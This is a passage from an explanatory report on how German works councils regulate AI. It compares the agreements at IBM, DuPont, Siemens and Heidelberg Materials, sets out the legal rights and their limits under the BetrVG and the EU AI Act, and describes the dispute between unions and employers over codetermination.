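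The works council did get binding rules for a data lake. They set minimum standards for applications that access it, even those that process no personal data on employees. The works council also receives a full list of these applications every year.

By February 2026 the cards had become part of Siemens's compliance process for introducing IT systems, according to a presentation by Kuttner, a member of the central works council (*Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!*, 2026). That makes them harder to ignore, but Kuttner lists no general works agreement on AI among the things Siemens has regulated. Agreeing a framework is still one of the works council's six priorities.

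The workload has since grown. Kuttner counts several hundred funded applications based on large language models, and the works council now uses AI to check documents for matters subject to codetermination. It is also developing a partly automated assessment tool. Kuttner does not say how reliable these checks are.

IG Metall reports that a central works agreement at Siemens also launched a "transformation fund" in March 2026. The news report *Siemens Aktie* puts the fund at €50 million over five years, mainly for further training. The fund is not specifically for AI.

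### Heidelberg Materials: the existing procedure

Heidelberg Materials has no separate agreement on AI. Its group-wide agreement on introducing IT systems includes a system profile, in which the employer states what software it wants to introduce, where and when, which employees the software will affect and whether it will lead to personnel measures. The employer also states where the servers are and what data the software processes. Grasy and Seibold (2023), in *Etablierte Strukturen nutzen, um Bots und KI zu regeln*, report that management is willing to add questions to the profile when a new kind of system requires them.

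The group works council hears about systems at the planning stage, while the company is still comparing offers, so it can reject a function before the company has paid for it. Later the employer submits the completed profile for approval. Both the works council and the company's data protection officer must approve the system, and the works council consents only after the officer has given a positive assessment. The two also tell each other about any new system they hear of, which makes it difficult to introduce one unnoticed.

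This takes up to five meetings a month for a large system. Even so, approval times for complex systems such as Microsoft 365 fell from at least 12 months to between six and eight months, and simpler systems take three months. Grasy and Seibold attribute the improvement to growing experience and trust. They do not say how many systems these figures cover, so it is unclear how much the procedure contributed. The works council also lets the employer start introducing urgent systems before the process is complete, provided it removes them if the talks fail.

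Heidelberg Materials uses AI to control cement kilns and limestone mills, and software robots to copy tables and handle incoming invoices. According to the portrait, none of the AI processes employee data, so questions about training data and explainability did not arise. But the kiln system, as described there, can compare how individual control-room operators run a kiln and combine their methods. If the records identify the operators, even indirectly through shift plans, they are data about how employees work.

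The robots had not led to any job losses by 2023, but the works council expects AI to replace some kiln jobs completely in the long run and doubts that the company can retrain everyone affected. For now, many employees welcome the system because it keeps production going on understaffed shifts.

### Who decides what counts as AI, and who has the last word?

The IBM and DuPont agreements and the Siemens cards don't define AI. The works councils feared that a narrow definition would exclude systems they wanted to regulate. Heidelberg Materials hardly needs a definition because all software goes through the same procedure. At IBM, management and the works council decide together whether something is AI and, according to Remers, the works council's view prevails in case of doubt.

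This is riskier at DuPont, where the agreement forbids AI without defining it. Grasy and colleagues describe the term as a kind of placeholder that the employer signed. The works council can try to apply it to new functions, but management can argue that a new report uses ordinary statistics, not AI. The bans on automated decisions and suggestions are more robust because they apply whatever technology is used.

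At Siemens, arguing over the term "AI" took up a lot of time. The term mattered less legally than management implied, because works councils have a codetermination right over monitoring technology whether or not it is AI, and they also have rights over guidelines for selecting staff. The Weizenbaum survey showed that the problem also occurs elsewhere.

In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a later guide for IG Metall, Grasy puts more weight on definitions, calling defining AI an important and difficult task for a framework agreement. That makes sense if the agreement imposes extra duties only on AI, since both sides then need to know when those duties apply.

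The rule that a human makes the final decision is clearest at IBM, where AI may prepare decisions about employees but not make them. DuPont's agreement also rules out suggestions by AI. The Siemens card includes a question about which human decision a system supports, but does not itself forbid automated decisions. At Heidelberg Materials, the kiln system makes routine adjustments and the operator intervenes when something goes badly wrong.

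Grasy and colleagues point out that people under time pressure may not question a recommendation even when they are allowed to. To disagree with a system, a manager would need time, enough information and permission. The portraits contain no figures on how often managers overrule a system. None of the four cases refers to Article 22 of the GDPR, which already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

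All four works councils wanted to be involved early, but only Heidelberg Materials had an established routine for involving its works council at the planning stage. Ordinary employees played almost no part in any of the cases. IBM's employees received information through meetings and newsletters, and at Heidelberg Materials the works council could informally ask those affected. DuPont's negotiating group had 25 members, but the employees' side consisted of works council members and their advisers. Grasy and colleagues suggest that framework agreements are too abstract for employees to take part in. That may explain the lack of participation at IBM, but Workday and the kiln system were concrete enough for employees to take part.

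### An illustration: software that ranks job applicants

In this invented example, each company wants to buy the same tool, which reads applications, scores every applicant and shows recruiters a ranked list. The outcomes are inferences from the rules described above.

At IBM, the tool would probably fall into category 3 or 4, like software for career planning. IBM and the works council would have to agree on detailed rules and, in category 4, consult the ethics council. If the tool automatically rejected everyone below a certain score, it would fall into category 5 and IBM could not introduce it. The feedback loop would help employees applying for another post, but it was not designed for external applicants.

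DuPont could not use the tool within Workday, even if a recruiter made the final choice, because the Workday agreement rules out automated preselection. If the company bought the tool as a separate product, that agreement would not cover it, and the works council would have to negotiate again.

Siemens would have to fill in an AI Card. From the card, the works council would learn what data the supplier had used for training, whether the data included subgroups by age or sex, and how recruiters could correct a score. The card contains no ban, so if the answers were unsatisfactory, the works council would have to rely on its statutory rights, particularly those over selection guidelines.

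Heidelberg Materials would present the tool to the works council while still comparing suppliers, and the data protection officer would also have to approve it. The works council could demand a version without the ranking. But the standard questions cover only servers, data and affected employees, so to find out whether the scores were fair, the works council would first have to add questions about training data and explainability. It had not needed these for the kilns.

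## What does the I.M.U. advise works councils, and where does the advice meet its limits?

The I.M.U. advises works councils to get involved while the employer is still planning an AI system, to focus on how it will affect employees, and to bring in outside help. German law supports some of this advice much better than the rest. A works council can block a system capable of monitoring employees, but it has far less power to find out how the system works or to prevent job losses.

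### The AI material on the Mitbestimmungsportal

The Mitbestimmungsportal is the foundation's free website of practical material for works councils, staff councils and employee members of supervisory boards. As of September 2026, it had a subject area on technology and digitalisation, several toolboxes for works councils and a directory of experts, as the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's menu for the site shows. It also offers short introductions called *Wissen kompakt* ("knowledge in brief"). In a leaflet on AI, the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung recommends four of them:

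- *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* ("The codetermined algorithm"), by Welf Schröter, deals with what is really new about AI and how much codetermination has to change as a result.
- *Technikfolgen bewerten* ("Assessing the effects of technology"), by Jens Göcking and Christoph Grüninger, presents methods for recognising the effects of a new technology early.
- An introduction to "smart data" and AI, by Simon Beesch and Alexander Bullinger, covers current uses, possible changes to work and the technology's limits.
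- A module on digitalisation and health, by Michael Gümbel and Sandra Etzold, explains the health risks of digital work and the rights of employee representatives.

A works council preparing for talks about AI would be mistaken to skip the module on health, because health protection is one of the few subjects besides monitoring on which the council can force the employer to negotiate.

### The recommended steps

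The advice that Grasy and colleagues draw from their four companies and from the law amounts to roughly this course of action:

1. Get involved at the planning stage, and stay involved for as long as the system is in use, especially if it changes through feedback.
2. Establish what the system does and which employees it affects.
3. Rate the risk, by asking what could go wrong and how likely that is.
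4. Bring in experts and work closely with the company's data protection officer. Outside advice is particularly useful for precise rules on purposes, access rights and deletion.
5. Agree limits with the employer, and make sure that people have a real chance to question what the system recommends.
6. Train employees before the system arrives. Heidelberg Materials does so ahead of every change and puts its courses online afterwards. Works council members need training too. Those at Siemens found a lack of expertise at every level of the company, including their own.
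7. Check whether the employer keeps to the rules.

The order is flexible. A works council that can't tell what a system does will need the expert before it can rate the risk.

All this takes time, and Gerst states in *Mitbestimmte KI*, a set of slides for IG Metall, that works councils seldom have enough time or information, and that the gaps are larger in smaller establishments. Smaller establishments also face a legal limit. Grasy and colleagues suggest that works councils set up a specialised IT or AI committee, but the law allows this only in establishments with more than 100 employees.

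### Getting information in time

Grasy and colleagues point out that the 2021 reform created no new codetermination rights. When an employer plans to use AI, the reformed law only obliges it to inform and consult the works council. After explaining its plans and listening to the objections, the employer may go ahead unless another right applies.

In the same study's legal chapter, Ernesto Klengel acknowledges that information rights often fail in practice and blames weak sanctions. Under § 121 BetrVG, an employer that informs the works council late, incompletely or not at all risks a fine of at most €10,000, which a large company will hardly notice. Another problem is that the rights apply to the individual establishment, while companies usually choose IT systems centrally.

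A foreign parent company makes it harder for the works council to get information. If a US parent chooses a personnel system for all its subsidiaries, the German managers may have seen only a sales presentation. They can then truthfully tell the works council that they don't have the information it wants. In some circumstances the works council may be able to demand it from the parent, but according to Klengel, lawyers disagree about the details.

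Klengel argues that an employer who doesn't know how a purchased AI system works must in principle get the information from the vendor, but legal practice has not yet worked out what this means for AI. Because vendors guard their methods, a works council can be legally entitled to the information and still receive a description too vague to use.

Klengel recommends a less obvious route through the economic committee (Wirtschaftsausschuss), which discusses a company's economic affairs with management. If the employer refuses to give the committee information, the works council first tries to reach an agreement. If that fails, the conciliation board decides, at the employer's expense, and the employer has to comply. Employers often object that the information is secret. Klengel replies that they need concrete grounds, not just speculation, to show both an objective interest in complete secrecy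 and a danger that committee members will leak the information. But this committee, too, exists only in companies with more than 100 permanent employees.

Employers also have reasons to involve the works council early. *German co-determination framework for employers* (Covington, 2026), a law firm's overview for companies, advises employers to assess early whether they must involve the council. An employer that discovers a codetermination right only after buying a system may have to pay for software it can't yet switch on.

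### Rating risks and hiring an expert

A works council can rate a system's risks as high, but the rating alone does not give it a right to stop the system. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court refused a group works council's request to stop an employer from allowing staff to use ChatGPT. The employees used it in a web browser through their own private accounts, so the employer could not see what they did, and the court found no codetermination right over monitoring. A works council is in a much stronger position if the company provides the accounts and can view the logs, even though the effects on the work may be the same.

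Works councils can also use their codetermination right over health protection under § 87(1) no. 7 BetrVG. Klengel includes mental strain here, for instance from overload while a system is being introduced. To use this right, a works council needs evidence of a hazard in the particular workplace, and general worries about AI are unlikely to be enough.

The works council's position is weaker on jobs. In survey results that Gerst presents, 73% of respondents named easier work as a consequence of AI at their site, but 20% named job cuts. The works council can propose ways of securing employment, and the employer has to discuss them. If introducing AI amounts to a major change of operations (Betriebsänderung), the employer must also negotiate how to carry out the change and a social plan (Sozialplan) to compensate employees for the disadvantages. The conciliation board can impose a social plan,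 but it can't forbid the change. Grasy and colleagues found no AI-related job cuts in the four companies they studied but leave the long-term effects open.

Although the reform made it easier to call in an expert, Klengel notes that the works council still has to agree with the employer on who the expert will be and on what terms, such as the daily rate. If they can't agree, the works council can ask a labour court to decide, which takes time. Where the works council has a codetermination right, the delay mainly hurts the employer, which can't introduce the system in the meantime. If it has only a right to information, the employer can go ahead with the system during the dispute.

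### Limits, training and compliance

The law helps the works council most when the employer needs its consent. If the employer introduces a system without that consent, or breaks the resulting works agreement, the works council can demand that the employer stop immediately and can go to court to enforce this. It can also use its rights over hiring and transfers, as the works council at Siemens does when AI helps to preselect applicants.

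In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded an employee €200 because the employer, while testing the personnel system Workday, had passed more personal data to another company in its group than the works agreement allowed. The sum is small, but the same breach can affect thousands of employees. The European Court of Justice had ruled earlier in the case that a works agreement cannot lower the GDPR's standards, so an employer and a works council can't make an unlawful use of data lawful by agreeing to it.

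The works council has a codetermination right over introducing training if the employer changes employees' tasks so much that their skills are no longer sufficient (§ 97(2) BetrVG). This right is harder to use for general courses on the risks of AI, which the works councils in the portraits also wanted.

Works councils have a statutory duty to check compliance. If a works council finds a breach, Klengel suggests complaining to the employer, raising the matter at a staff meeting, or turning to the data protection officer or a whistleblowing channel. All of these steps require records. At the time of the study, Heidelberg Materials was developing a workflow system that would inform the works council and the data protection officer simultaneously and identically about new or changed software, and keep all questions and answers. Most companies with central agreements also have a gap between the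 people who negotiated the rules and the local works councils that see how managers use the system. Grasy and colleagues raise this problem but offer no solution.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The study by Grasy and colleagues appeared in February 2024, four months before the EU adopted the AI Act, and treats the law as something works councils should monitor. Works councils therefore can't rely on the study to explain employers' current duties.

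The Act classes many AI systems used in employment as high-risk. These include systems for selecting applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks on the basis of behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating performance. An employer that uses such a system must, under Article 26:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system runs;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
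- make sure that input data are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it has them;
- inform employees' representatives and the affected employees before using the system at work.

People subject to certain decisions based on a high-risk system can also demand an explanation of the system's role. A company that breaches its duties under Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). This is much more than the BetrVG's €10,000. But public authorities impose the fines, and the Act gives works councils no right to veto a system. An employer could also meet the Act's duty to inform them after buying the system, which is later than the BetrVG allows.

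According to slides by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) for a briefing in February 2026, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, while its prohibitions and general provisions have been in force since 2 February 2025. The prohibitions include systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. However, the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems used in employment. A works council should therefore check the current version of Article 113 before telling an employer that these duties already apply.

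The Act defines AI broadly, but Gerst's *KI und Macht*, another set of slides for IG Metall, points to a source of uncertainty. Under recital 12, the term should not cover systems that only carry out rules laid down by people. A simple software robot that copies invoices would therefore fall outside the Act, but the works council may still have a say because the robot logs who started it.

### Employers' guides and union models

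Employers' organisations also publish advice on AI agreements. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide by the digital industry association Bitkom, covers the main elements of such an agreement. It has a chapter on when an AI agreement is the right approach, followed by about seven pages on data protection and about three on labour law.

IG Metall's guide, to which Grasy contributed, concentrates on framework agreements. Ranft and Wannöffel provide the complete model text described earlier, which was developed in the publicly funded research project HUMAINE. Both therefore differ most obviously from Bitkom on whether a company needs a separate AI agreement. The portraits support both positions. Heidelberg Materials managed with its existing IT procedure, whereas IBM's works council wanted a separate AI agreement.

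The two sides also have much in common. The foreword to IG Metall's guide describes AI as necessary to strengthen the German economy and as a basis for skilled jobs. Fraunhofer IAO's *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026) presents ten principles for combining innovation with employees' interests, which the applied research institute agreed with the services union ver.di.

Employers nevertheless have a strong argument about speed. Even the well-practised procedure at Heidelberg Materials took at least half a year for a complex system, by which time a cloud supplier may have changed the product. Such a wait is hard to justify for a company that only wants to try out a translation tool. Gerst lists higher costs, delays and diluted aims among the objections to employee participation. But employers can also cause the delay themselves, by asking the works council late or by not knowing what they have bought.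 A framework agreement that lets harmless systems through quickly, such as those in IBM's two lowest categories, would answer part of the complaint.

Employers also have a fair point about legal certainty. DuPont's agreement, for example, bans AI in one system without defining the term, so management can't be sure which future functions it has given up. Employers aren't the only ones who want more clarity, as Grasy and colleagues report a widespread wish for a clear definition of AI and for better codetermination rights.

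### The dispute over changing the law

The unions want the legislature to close some of these gaps. In 2022, labour lawyers and trade unionists published a draft for a modern Works Constitution Act on behalf of the DGB, the union confederation. Klengel writes that the draft addresses the weaknesses in the rules on AI, including the need to agree on the expert. The DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026) again calls for new and clear rules on codetermination, but concedes that reliable studies of AI's effects on employees are rare.

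The BDA, the confederation of employers' associations, takes the opposite view in *KI im Betrieb Rechtssicherheit schaffen* (2024), arguing that changes to codetermination or employee data law must not make it harder or slower to introduce AI. It also opposes German additions to the AI Act and wants a single national contact point, so that companies get consistent answers about what the Act requires. By September 2026 the dispute had shifted to existing rights. IG Metall rejected employers' proposals to restrict the rights of works councils, according to the dpa-AFX report *IG Metall* (2026).

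The two confederations have since agreed on a joint position on AI's opportunities for the economy but not on the role of codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026), a December report on the financial news site FinanzNachrichten.

Klengel (2026) argues in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that works councils are doing their best to reduce the risks of AI, but that standards and rules above company level will be indispensable in the medium term. Suppliers' failure to explain their software is a good reason to agree. A vendor may sell the same personnel software to hundreds of German companies, and each works council has to find out separately how it works, often without getting a satisfactory answer. A law or an industry-wide collective agreement could set disclosure requirements for all these companies at once, including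 those whose works councils have no AI committee and no time to set one up. But a collective agreement needs the employers' consent, and the BDA opposes new legal obligations that would slow down the use of AI.
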